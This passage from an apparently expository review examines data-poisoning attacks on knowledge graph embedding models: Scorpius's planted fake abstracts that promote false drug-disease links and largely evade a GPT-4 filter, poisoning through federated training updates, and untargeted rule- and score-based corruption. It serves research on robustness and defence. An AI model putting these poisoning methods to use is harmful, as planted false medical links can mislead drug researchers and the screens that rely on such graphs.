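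The experiments on decoy triples did not allow this edit, because filtered ranking would have removed the added triple from the list. Yang and colleagues describe ranking all drugs without such a filter, so a disease's established treatments stay in the list, and a dozen of them could fill the top ten. That may be why more than a third of the planted links stayed outside the top ten even though the model had trained on them.

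For the full attack, they took the 80 drugs that Medline mentions most often and paired each with five random diseases, for 400 targets. They do not mention checking whether the drugs treat the diseases they were paired with, so a few of these links may be true. For each target, they added one abstract to the collection, rebuilt the graph and retrained the model. The result therefore measures the effect of a single planted document, unlike the experiments in earlier sections, which made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

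Adding one abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The article's main text does not specify the embedding model used or the strictness of the defender's filter. Direct links had a lower figure, 64.3%, even though they should usually have the stronger effect. The two experiments therefore probably differ in the models or pairs they count. The main text also reports no random baseline, but this matters less here than for degradation. Retraining noise easily moves a link out of first place, but it would rarely move one from a rank in the hundreds into the top ten.

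Part of the explanation is that an attacker promoting a false link has no existing evidence in the graph to overcome, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggested for decoys. The graph is also fairly sparse. Its entities have about ten links each, or about five triples per entity if each link counts at both ends, compared with 18.7 in FB15k-237. The promoted drugs were the most common ones and must have had far more links than that, so the attack probably worked mostly by moving the vectors of the obscure diseases. Further tests fit this account. Rare drugs, and drugs that Yang and colleagues had made "new" by deleting all their links, were easier to promote than common ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison.

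Scorpius also has a version that promotes a drug for all diseases at once. This version ranks drugs with PageRank, an algorithm that scores an entity by the links pointing to it, so its results are not evidence about embedding models. In this setting, a single abstract promoted a drug much less than a link inserted directly into the graph did.

### How easily a reader or a filter would notice

Yang and colleagues judged the text partly by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. The Scorpius abstracts had lower perplexity than ChatGPT's, and in the article's summary they take this as a sign that people could not detect the abstracts efficiently. That inference is weak because Scorpius writes two versions of each abstract and keeps the one with the lower perplexity, which partly explains the low values. Some detectors also treat low perplexity as a sign of machine-written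 text.

The direct tests are better evidence. Human evaluators could not easily tell the planted abstracts from human-written ones. GPT-4, used as a filter, let through 78.2% of the planted abstracts even at its strict setting. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this figure does not show how well a current model would detect fake abstracts or write them.

A second filter removes extracted links that look untrustworthy, without using the text. The attack still raised ranks substantially at the filter's low and medium settings. At the high setting the effect was much smaller, but the filter also removed many real links, which made the graph less useful for finding drugs.

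### Poisoning through shared training

Federated training lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train embeddings together without showing each other their graphs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the first such system, FedE, in a 2022 paper on the privacy of federated training. Each participant trains on its own graph and sends its entity vectors to a server. The server combines the vectors and returns the result, and the participants continue training from there.

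*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) shows how one participant can use this exchange to make another participant's model predict chosen false facts. The attacker cannot see or edit the victim's graph, so it first infers which relations the graph contains. It then creates false triples with these relations, trains a private "shadow" model on them, and sends updates derived from that model to the server. The attacker adjusts these updates as training proceeds.

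In TransE, for example, shared vectors reveal relations because o − s is close to r if (s, r, o) is in the victim's graph. An attacker who knows one pair of entities with this relation can look for other pairs with the same difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already warned that entity vectors can reveal whether two entities have a specific relation in someone's private graph.

The attacker might spread the change over many rounds. Suppose three participants have equal weight in an average, and the two honest ones send 1.0 and 1.2 for one coordinate of a drug's vector. To bring the average to 2.0 in a single round, the attacker must send 3.8, which would stand out. The honest participants would also pull the value back when they next trained on their own data. Smaller updates are less conspicuous and let the attacker respond to that pull.

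The attack achieved a 100% success rate with TransE on WN18RR and hardly changed the model's performance on its original task. This is probably one of the easier cases because WN18RR is very sparse. The rate can't be compared with the 71.3% for Scorpius because the two attacks use different graphs, models and definitions of success.

A poisoned triple affects the vectors only through training, where every other triple about the same entities also affects them. A federated attacker can change the vectors directly by sending a poisoned update. The update can in principle contain any numbers, including ones that no set of real entities and relations would produce, so the attacker can skip CRIAGE's lossy last step of turning an ideal vector back into a triple.

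A poisoned triple stays in the graph, where a curator can find it and look up its source. A federated attack adds no false triple to the victim's graph, so the evidence is in the updates that the server received, if it kept them, and in the victim's predictions.

### Curation and retraining

Yang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are impractical because they require direct access to the graph. Such access is hard to get for many medical graphs, but not for open ones such as Wikidata. Their own experiment put the fake abstracts straight into a copy of the database, whereas a real attacker would face the difficult step of getting them published. A journal would expect a full paper and normally send it to reviewers. Preprint servers check less, and some of the software that built COVID-19 graphs reads preprints.

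To test whether peer review makes a graph harder to poison, Yang and colleagues compared a graph from a year of preprints on the server bioRxiv with a Medline graph cut down to the same number of entities. When the attack promoted a drug for one disease, the bioRxiv graph was easier to poison at every filter setting. When it promoted a drug for all diseases, the bioRxiv graph was easier to poison only at the low setting. Yang and colleagues attribute the Medline graph's greater resistance to the higher quality of reviewed papers. But they did not match the number of links. Medline covers far more papers, so its graph probably had more links per entity, which alone could make it harder to poison.

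Peer review may also be a weaker barrier than the comparison assumes. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) calls fake research a thriving business and argues that journals have largely stopped guaranteeing the information they publish. It counts 33,236 Scopus-indexed papers about fraud and misconduct, but that number measures interest in the subject, not how many fake papers pass peer review.

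Before a highly ranked drug was put into use, researchers would normally read the evidence behind the suggestion and test it in the laboratory. An indirect link makes the evidence more confusing to read, because a search for papers on the drug and the disease would find nothing, and the one false claim concerns a gene. The more likely harm is wasted research. Yang and colleagues point to drug developers that already use such graphs, and interest in them has continued. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) describes large biomedical graphs as a practical basis for AI-powered discovery, citing one on the scale of the whole PubMed database, and mentions Scorpius as a known vulnerability of graphs drawn from the literature.

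Some systems use a medical graph to catch errors from other sources. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues poisoned the training text of language models, then used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the models' answers. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. If such a graph contained a planted link, the screen could let through a false claim that matched it.

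Both attacks also depend on when the model is trained. Scorpius works only if the owner rebuilds the graph and retrains the model after the abstract appears, but the attacker can wait months for this to happen. The false triple will affect every later model until someone removes the abstract or the link. A federated attacker has to take part during training. If the victim later trained a new model from scratch on its own graph alone, the false prediction should disappear, but the victim would also lose what it had gained from the honest participants.

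## Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

Scorpius and the attacks before it change the rank of a link the attacker has chosen. An untargeted attacker instead wants the retrained model to give worse answers overall. The measure of success is the fall in MRR or Hits@10 over the whole test set, which the attacker never sees. A few edits can't lower accuracy that widely, so the edit budget is a share of the training graph, between 2% and 25% in most of the work below. The standard targeted test makes only about 100 edits in all.

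Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, compare an attack that lowers accuracy across the whole graph to denial of service, giving the example of an attacker who wants to disrupt the chatbots on a government's web pages. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, consider untargeted attacks more practical than targeted ones because an attacker can't know which links a deployed system will be asked to predict. That is a problem for an attacker trying to lower a benchmark score, but one who wants to promote a particular drug already knows which link to target.

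### Random corruption

The simplest untargeted attack is to corrupt triples at random. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on five multiplicative and related models (DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, MuRE and Keci) using five graphs: FB15k-237, WN18RR, KINSHIP (family ties, 104 entities), UMLS (medical concepts, 135 entities) and NELL-995-h100 (automatically extracted facts, 22,411 entities). They replaced the subject or the relation in 1% to 64% of the training examples and repeated each experiment five times.

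The models tolerated a lot of corruption. On four of the graphs, nearly all the models got clearly worse at corruption levels of 32% and 64%. The decline began at lower levels on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, for example at 8% for MuRE and Keci on FB15k-237. On NELL-995-h100, corruption had little or no effect, and small amounts raised the MRR of every model except MuRE. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the models from overfitting.

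The procedure may explain some of this tolerance. As they describe it, the procedure corrupts part of each batch during training rather than the stored graph. If it draws a new part on every pass, then at 8% the model still sees a typical example intact in about 92 of its 100 passes. A poisoned graph contains the same errors on every pass. Memariani and colleagues later corrupted the stored NELL-995-h100 graph at random, and changing 6% of the triples lowered MRR by 3% to 12%.

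Kapoor and colleagues also added noise to the vectors and flipped the labels that mark which objects are correct. Flipping the labels severely reduced accuracy, because inverting them for one subject and relation in WN18RR amounts to adding about 41,000 false triples. Someone who can only edit the graph can't carry out either attack.

### Weakening true rules and teaching false ones

Zhao and colleagues try to do better than chance by attacking the rules that summarise a graph. A rule's support is the number of its predictions that appear in the graph, and its confidence is the share of its predictions that do. In the eight-triple graph, the rule that people live where their employer is based has a support of 2 and a confidence of 2/3.

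To discredit this rule, an attacker should delete its conclusions. Deleting (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) lowers support to 1 and confidence to 1/3. Deleting (Acme, based in, Lisbon) also lowers support to 1 but raises confidence to 1, because the rule then makes only one prediction, which is correct.

The attack learns its rules with NCRL, a neural network that also predicts links. NCRL samples paths through the graph, merges the relations along each path into a single vector, and compares this vector with every relation in the graph. The resulting attention weights serve as the rules' confidences, which are therefore the network's estimates rather than shares counted in the graph. Zhao and colleagues use rules with two triples in the body.

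To choose deletions, the attacker takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and finds all the triples in the graph that they predict. Each triple's influence score is the average or maximum confidence of the rules that predict it. The attacker deletes the highest-scoring triples until the budget runs out.

For additions, the attacker starts from the ten least confident rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the body. The replacement r′ is the relation with the highest correlation with the old one, r:

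cor(r → r′) = entities that occur with both r and r′ / entities that occur with r

This keeps the body satisfiable. In the eight-triple graph, no entity occurs with both "based in" and "friend of", so swapping one for the other would produce a rule that never applies. One poor rule is that people work where their friends work. Replacing the "works for" in its body with "lives in", which ties for the highest correlation, gives the worse rule that people work for the city where their friend lives. This rule predicts (Ben, works for, Oslo), and the attacker adds that triple. The correlation check covers only the body, so the added triples can be as absurd as CRIAGE's, and a type check would catch this one.

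### Results for seven models

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of model. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx learn from individual triples. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors. RNNLogic and NCRL predict links with learned rules. The table gives Hits@10 in percent when the attacker may delete or add 10% of the training triples, which is about 27,000 on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. In each pair, the first figure is for random edits and the second for the rule-based attack.

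| | Clean | Deletion | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FB15k-237** | | | |
| TransE | 48.2 | 45.4 / 44.8 | 44.3 / 42.3 |
| DistMult | 40.4 | 38.5 / 37.5 | 40.9 / 38.3 |
| ComplEx | 43.0 | 41.0 / 40.2 | 43.7 / 41.3 |
| R-GCN | 42.7 | 40.4 / 39.7 | 39.8 / 40.3 |
| CompGCN | 53.3 | 49.4 / 49.2 | 52.6 / 53.0 |
| RNNLogic | 48.5 | 45.3 / 38.1 | 47.9 / 47.5 |
| NCRL | 54.1 | 54.0 / 48.4 | 49.9 / 49.2 |
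| **WN18RR** | | | |
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 47.1 / 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 / 44.9 | 51.6 / 47.7 |
| ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 / 47.4 | 54.5 / 52.4 |
| R-GCN | 42.5 | 38.9 / 35.5 | 41.8 / 42.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 / 44.3 | 51.6 / 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 / 36.3 | 50.0 / 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 / 61.1 | 53.0 / 43.7 |

Against the five models that don't use rules, the chosen deletions lower accuracy more than random ones do, by about one point or less on FB15k-237 and by three to four points on WN18RR. Most of the damage therefore comes from deleting a tenth of the graph, regardless of which triples are chosen. A stronger attack on WN18RR may exist, because rules with two triples in the body exclude symmetry, the one-triple rule that Betz and colleagues found behind many predictions on that graph.

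The additions worked on TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, but random additions did more harm to both graph neural networks on both graphs. The largest effect was on WN18RR, where the additions cut DistMult's MRR from 0.39 to 0.24. Its Hits@10 fell by only five points, so many correct answers must have lost the top places but stayed in the top ten. The choice of replacement relation was essential, since DistMult's MRR was 0.40 when Zhao and colleagues picked the relation at random.

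NCRL had the largest relative loss from additions, 28% of its Hits@10 on WN18RR. It predicts only through rules, so one false rule can spoil its answers for a whole relation. But the attacker had used NCRL itself to find the rules, which is close to knowing the victim's model. With rules from RNNLogic, the loss was 21%, and random additions caused a loss of 13%. NCRL does seem fragile, though less so than the 28% loss suggests. Deletions on WN18RR did not lower its accuracy but lowered RNNLogic's by 31%, so it makes little sense to generalize about the robustness of rule-based models.

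Zhao and colleagues also adapted three of Bhardwaj and colleagues' targeted attacks by using random training triples as targets. On WN18RR, deletions chosen this way mostly did less damage than random deletions. One likely reason is that the targets stay in the graph, so the model still trains on the facts whose supporting evidence the attacker removes.

In another test, the rule-based additions lowered accuracy more than the composition attack did with the same number of edits, on test triples that TransE ranked in the top ten. On WN18RR, the rule-based additions lowered MRR from 0.42 to 0.37, while the composition attack lowered it to 0.40. The composition attack is a weak baseline here, since it had improved TransE's performance on that graph in 2021.

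### Sorting triples by their scores

Memariani and colleagues choose triples by plausibility score instead of by rules. They did not compare the two methods, because Zhao and colleagues' code was not public and learning rules takes extra computation. Their attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the graph and score every training triple.
2. Sort the triples by score and cut the list into ten bands of equal size, from Q1 (least plausible) to Q10 (most plausible).
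3. Draw triples at random from one band until the budget of 2%, 4% or 6% of the training graph is used up.
4. In each of these triples, replace the subject, relation or object with a random alternative.

Each band holds 10% of the triples, so the smallest budget corrupts one fifth of a band and the largest corrupts three fifths. The baseline follows *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) and makes the same kind of replacement in triples drawn from the whole graph.

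The experiments covered the five graphs above and eight models, with six random seeds per setting. Among the models, TransH is a variant of TransE that projects entities onto a plane specific to the relation, RotatE treats a relation as a rotation, and QMult and DualE use numbers with more components than ComplEx's complex numbers. The table shows the percentage by which MRR fell at the 6% budget, first for random corruption and then for the most harmful of the ten bands.

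| | KINSHIP | UMLS | FB15k-237 | NELL-995-h100 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 5.9 / 20.6 | 9.1 / 12.4 | 4.4 / 6.3 | 11.5 / 15.0 | 10.2 / 13.8 |
| DistMult | 8.4 / 13.3 | 14.7 / 16.5 | 8.2 / 12.4 | 2.9 / 11.9 | 12.2 / 13.5 |
| ComplEx | 9.8 / 12.5 | 14.9 / 16.9 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 6.3 / 13.9 | 17.2 / 25.8 |
| DualE | 11.1 / 13.1 | 15.9 / 19.0 | 5.5 / 8.8 | 4.3 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 44.5 |
| QMult | 10.1 / 14.1 | 15.3 / 18.6 | 5.1 / 7.7 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 11.1 / 13.8 |
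| Keci | 11.7 / 13.3 | 13.1 / 16.0 | 9.3 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 13.5 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| RotatE | 6.5 / 8.5 | 10.1 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.2 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 14.6 |
| MuRE | 9.3 / 11.8 | 15.1 / 18.0 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 9.6 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 16.5 |

On the three denser graphs (KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237), the most harmful bands were usually in the upper part of the list, often Q7 to Q9, while Q10 was less harmful. On the sparse graphs (NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR), the most harmful bands were more often in the lower half, though this varied between models and budgets.

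Memariani and colleagues explain the pattern by separating a triple's plausibility from its influence. In a dense graph, the model has hardly learned the lowest-scoring triples, so changing them does little damage. Many other triples support the highest-scoring ones and compensate when they change. Triples just below the top have shaped the vectors but have fewer substitutes. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of only two facts about its entity, so replacing it changes half the evidence. They did not measure how much support the triples in each band had, so this remains a hypothesis. It is compatible with the near-zero rank correlation between score and influence in the CRIAGE experiments, because a rank correlation can miss an effect that rises and then falls.

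### How much the bands add

The table overstates the advantage of choosing a band. It compares one random baseline with the worst of ten results, which would look bad even if the bands were all alike. If noise gave each band's average a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest of the ten averages would exceed the true value by about 3 points even if the bands were equal, which is about the same as the median gap in the table.

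There are signs that the noise is that large. A random sample draws on all ten bands, so corrupting it should do roughly their average damage, and no more than the worst band. Yet in 5 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget, corrupting a random sample did more damage than corrupting any one band. With RotatE on UMLS, the difference was almost 4 points. The results for DualE on WN18RR, which include the paper's largest figure, are also erratic. MRR fell by 38% when the attacker corrupted 2% of the triples from the worst band, but by only 32% at 4%. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) identifies four sources of this variation in training: the choice of negative examples, the order of the triples, the starting values of the parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

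Memariani and colleagues tested each band against the baseline for statistical significance. Ten bands for each of the 120 combinations required 1,200 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce at least 30 significant results in the harmful direction. The clustering of significant results in the upper bands of the dense graphs is therefore stronger evidence than any single result.

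Even if a cluster is real, the band could be harmful because of the relations in it. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind The Margins* that raw scores are not comparable across relations, because each query has its own range of scores. Bands cut from one global list may therefore partly sort triples by relation.

*Mind The Margins* avoids this problem by comparing each triple only with wrong objects for the same query. A triple's margin is its score minus the 99th percentile of the wrong objects' scores. On FB15k-237, about 145 wrong objects still outscore a triple whose margin is just above zero. Memariani and colleagues sorted triples by margin and tested deletions and additions separately, with six models, seven graphs and budgets of 2% to 10%.

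Deleting triples from the middle of the list usually did the most damage, and random deletion rarely did. Adding triples did less damage. At the 10% budget, the most harmful additions lowered MRR by at most 14%, and they usually gave a query an object with a low margin. Additions with high-margin objects often improved the model, probably because some of these triples were true facts missing from the graph. These results are again for the most extreme of several strategies, and each configuration counts as one experiment, so individual figures are unreliable. For example, the worst drop for Keci on FB15k-237 was 24% with 6% of triples deleted, 12% with 8% and 61% with 10%.

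In the score-band paper, Memariani and colleagues propose replacing a triple with a false one that the model scores as plausible, so that the edit attracts less attention. Given the finding on additions, however, a more plausible replacement is likely to do less harm and may even improve the model's accuracy.

### Whether an attacker would need the scores

The score-band attack assumes that a public prediction service returns a plausibility score for any triple. Such a service is conceivable, but its scores would have to be comparable across queries. Applying the same increasing function, such as the logistic function, to every score preserves their order. But if the service rescaled each query's candidate scores to add up to 1, or returned only ranks, the attacker could no longer sort the training triples into global bands.

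The attacker must also know which triples are in the training graph, and querying them all would take 272,115 queries for FB15k-237. Anyone with that list can train a surrogate model instead, as Memariani and colleagues did. They queried no deployed system, so their results are better evidence about an attacker who has the graph than about one who has only a prediction service. The results also do not show how well the attack would work with rounded scores, query limits or a service trained on a different version of the graph.

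*Mind The Margins* tests the more realistic case, in which the attacker selects edits without using the victim model's scores. It averages each triple's percentile rank across a group of substitute models instead. The patterns were broadly the same as with the victim's own scores, so hiding those scores would do little to protect a graph that anyone can download.

The number of edits is a greater obstacle. Even the smallest budget means thousands of replacements in FB15k-237, and random replacements will often put an entity of the wrong type in a triple. On a graph of a billion triples, 2% would be 20 million edits, as many as Wikidata receives from all its editors in about 23 days. An untargeted attack is more plausible against a small specialised graph, or from someone who controls one of the sources from which a program automatically builds the graph.

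## How damage grows with the number of edits

Attacks on a whole graph need thousands of edits, while most targeted attacks make only one or two per target. Few experiments have varied the number of edits per target, so there is little direct evidence of what an attacker would gain by making more.

### Why damage levels off

Zhang and colleagues published the first curves of damage against edit budget in 2019. They attacked TransE on WN18 with growing numbers of direct deletions and, separately, direct additions. Damage rose quickly in both cases and then levelled off. They explain that an attacker uses a small budget on the most damaging edits and, with a larger budget, soon runs out of them.

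The damage is likely to level off somewhat as edits are added. The method scores every candidate edit once, on the clean model, and makes the highest-scoring edits first, so each edit's predicted damage is no greater than that of the one before. Because the method doesn't rescore the candidates after each edit, a later edit may also repeat what an earlier one achieved.

The curves would probably flatten even if all edits were equally good. Falling from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a target's reciprocal rank by 0.5, but falling from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 0.05. A single deletion cut TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.11, so further deletions could lower it by at most another 0.11.

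Added triples also dilute one another's effect. In the rough model used earlier, an entity settles at the average of the positions that best fit its triples. If it has seven old triples and the attacker adds k new ones that all pull towards one point, it moves k/(7 + k) of the way there. The first addition moves it 12.5% of the original distance, but the seventh moves it less than 4% of that distance.

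In Banerjee and colleagues' results for DistMult on WN18, the damage also levels off as the budget grows, although their budget limits exposure risk instead of the number of edits. Raising the limit from 70% to 80% lowered MRR by 0.05, and raising it from 80% to 100% lowered MRR by only another 0.04.

More recent evidence comes from ordinary graphs, which have one kind of link. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) reports that allowing more edits made targeted attacks only slightly more successful but made untargeted attacks much more harmful. The suggested reason is that a few edits are enough to spoil one prediction. That may not hold for a knowledge graph in which many triples support the same prediction.

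### The experiments side by side

The table compares targeted attacks by how much further they lower MRR than random edits do. The last column is the MRR after random edits minus the MRR after the attack. The random edits are of the same kind as the attack's. Where a study offers a choice of random edits, the table uses those from the target's neighbourhood.

| Study | Graph and model | Edits per target | Clean | Random | Attack | Added damage |
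|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WN18, TransE | 1 deletion | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| | WN18, TransE | 6 additions | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| | FB15k, TransE | 4 deletions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| | FB15k, TransE | 8 additions | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, all test triples | WN18, DistMult | 1 addition | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
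| | YAGO3-10, DistMult | 1 addition | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| The same, 100 least certain | WN18, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| | YAGO3-10, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | WN18, DistMult | up to 50 additions | 0.47 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, instance attribution | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
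| | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, symmetry | WN18RR, DistMult | 2 additions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| | FB15k-237, ComplEx | 2 additions | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Betz and colleagues, rules | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.916 | 0.244 | 0.672 |
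| | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.876 | 0.119 |
| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.047 |
| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.027 |
| Li and colleagues, language model | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| | WN18RR, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 deletion | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
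| | FB15k-237, DistMult | 1 addition | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

Some rows show the best of several versions of an attack, which makes the attack look slightly stronger. The starting values also differ. The 2019 deletion attack on WN18 lowered MRR by only 0.25 more than random deletions did, but it left 31% of the MRR that remained after random deletions. The best attribution attack on WN18RR lowered MRR by 0.62 more than random deletions and left 29%. The two attacks did about the same relative damage, though to different models on different graphs.

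The number of edits explains little of the variation between rows. A single deletion from WN18RR added between 0.62 and 0.67, depending on which of three methods was used to choose it, whereas no single edit to FB15k-237 added more than 0.10.

### Sparse and dense graphs

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their targets had far fewer neighbours on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. They compared medians because the counts on FB15k-237 vary widely. Across the whole graph, an entity appears in an average of about 4 training triples on WN18RR and 37 on FB15k-237, so a target with two average entities has about 8 neighbours on WN18RR and 75 on FB15k-237. Deleting one triple would remove about an eighth of that target's neighbourhood on WN18RR, but little more than 1% on FB15k-237.

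Zhang and colleagues allowed more deletions on the denser graph, but not enough to match the difference in density. They allowed four deletions per target on FB15k, where an average entity has about 65 triples, and one on WN18, where an average entity has about 7. The budgets were therefore about 6% of an average entity's triples on FB15k and 14% on WN18.

Many targets on WN18RR seem to depend on a single triple. DistMult's MRR was 0.97 after random deletions from the whole graph, 0.87 after random deletions among the targets' neighbours, and 0.25 after the best-chosen deletions. If only one neighbour of each target matters and a random deletion among the neighbours removes it with probability q, then 0.97 − 0.72q = 0.87, so q ≈ 0.14, or about one in seven. This is close to the estimate of eight neighbours per target, and the neighbour that matters is probably the target's mirror. On FB15k-237,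 deleting a random neighbour lowered MRR hardly more than deleting a random triple from anywhere in the graph (to 0.66 and 0.68 respectively).

Under the averaging model, damage from deletions would speed up as the budget grows if predictions on FB15k-237 depend on groups of triples, as Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. This is the opposite of the 2019 curves. Suppose nine triples pull an entity towards the position that supports the target and one pulls it elsewhere, so that it settles 90% of the way to the supporting position. Deleting one of the nine moves it only to 89%, deleting five moves it to 80%, and deleting eight moves it to 50%. Deleting the ninth removes the support altogether.

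An influence score is a poor guide here because it estimates the effect of removing one triple while all the others stay. Each of the nine triples would score near zero. If the target had two such groups, an attacker who removed the highest-scoring triples might remove only part of each group.

The deletion experiments by Lawrence and colleagues on FB15k-237 fit this account. With one deletion, Gradient Rollback did about as well as random choice. With ten, the share of top predictions it changed was higher than under random choice, by 13 percentage points for DistMult and 11 for ComplEx. Sun and colleagues' results are less clear because they had no random baseline. On FB15k and FB15k-237, a single deletion did about half as much damage as up to four deletions did, but part of the damage from a single deletion is probably noise.

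The number of triples per entity only roughly predicts robustness. Entities in Nations appear in about 227 training triples on average, far more than in FB15k-237, yet deleting one triple chosen by Gradient Rollback changed DistMult's top prediction about twice as often as deleting a random one. Even when an entity has many triples, only a few may support a given prediction.

### Why deletions do more than additions

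In 2019 experiments on WN18, one deletion per target damaged TransE more than six additions. In 2025, Li and colleagues also found deletions more effective than additions, and they reported the same difference for the other attacks they tested.

An addition can do less damage than a deletion because it leaves the old evidence, such as a mirror triple, in the graph and has to outweigh it. Good additions are also harder to find, and sampling, an inverter network or a substitution rule may each miss the best one.

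A further reason may be that an added triple has a second entity, which can absorb part of the triple's effect. If an attacker adds a triple linking Lisbon to an obscure village, training can fit it by moving the village's embedding, which few other triples hold in place, and leave Lisbon's almost where it was. If so, an attacker should prefer a well-connected second entity. Li and colleagues do choose well-connected replacements, but because they expect them to be more misleading. No experiment has tested whether the second entity absorbs the effect.

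The averaging model predicts that additions should do more damage than deletions on dense graphs. In the example with nine supporting triples, adding one opposing triple moves the entity from 90% to 82%, while deleting a supporting one moves it only to 89%. In the best attribution attacks on DistMult, deletions still did more damage, but the gap was smaller on the denser graph. MRR was 0.64 lower after a deletion than after an addition on WN18RR, but only 0.05 lower on FB15k-237. Additions may do worse than predicted because the example assumes they pull straight in the harmful direction, which real ones rarely do.

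The symmetry attack is the main exception among additions, adding 0.29 on WN18RR with two triples per target. On DistMult, its reversed triples train the model on the decoys, so the attack does not have to shift the target's score directly.

### What the random baseline measures

Deleting one random triple per target, from anywhere in FB15k-237, lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, and adding one random triple per target lowered it to 0.66. The best-chosen deletion lowered it to 0.56, so only about a quarter of that 0.44 loss came from choosing the right triple.

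The faulty filter that Betz and colleagues discovered explains much of the rest, and how the experimenters chose targets probably explains most of what remains. They picked triples that one trained model ranked first, and some of these ranked first by luck.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test triples rank first in every training run and another 300 rank first in half the runs. Each run then ranks about 250 triples first, for a Hits@1 of about 0.25. If the experimenters take the 250 from one run as targets and retrain the model on the same graph, only about 175 of them (100 + 75) will still rank first. The targets' Hits@1 falls from 1.00 to about 0.70 without any attack.

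A rough calculation for ComplEx suggests that these two causes explain almost all of the drop in MRR after random deletions. Betz and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.756 when they changed only the filter, and 0.853 when they kept the correct filter and retrained on the unchanged graph. If the two losses are independent, together they leave an MRR of 0.756 × 0.853 ≈ 0.64. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.65 after random deletions from the whole graph. The calculation combines two sets of experiments and is only an inference.

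Other research confirms that retraining changes individual predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) shows that embedding models can perform almost equally well yet give conflicting answers to the same query. *Link Prediction or Perdition* reports tests of seven models with five random seeds each. DistMult's overall MRR on FB15k-237 had a standard deviation of only 0.002 between runs. Yet for most combinations of model and graph, two runs agreed on the top candidate for at most about 60% of queries. That figure includes queries the model gets wrong. Agreement is probably higher where the top candidate is correct, so the figure does not mean that 40% of targets would lose first place.

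TransE was much more stable, with agreement of 80% or more. This fits the attack experiments, in which TransE kept an MRR of 0.75 after random deletions from the whole of FB15k-237, while the other three models fell to between 0.63 and 0.68.

Fixing the random seed would not remove the noise. In the same tests, changing only the order of the training triples or only the type of graphics card caused about as much disagreement as changing every random factor at once. Deleting a triple can alter the order and batching of all the others, even with the same seed. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran their experiments on a shared cluster with three types of card, so the clean and poisoned models may have trained on different hardware.

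The noise is probably so much smaller on WN18RR because most targets there have a mirror triple in the training graph, which puts them first in almost every run. Betz and colleagues found that retraining alone left the targets' MRR at 0.98 or higher. Predictions on WN18RR are not more stable in general, since two runs of RotatE shared an average of only 2.3 of their top ten candidates, fewer than on FB15k-237.

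Other ways of choosing targets produce less noise. In their paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted any test triple ranked in the top ten as a target. The table shows the percentage by which random additions anywhere in FB15k-237 lowered the targets' MRR.

| Targets | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 34 | 37 | 27 |
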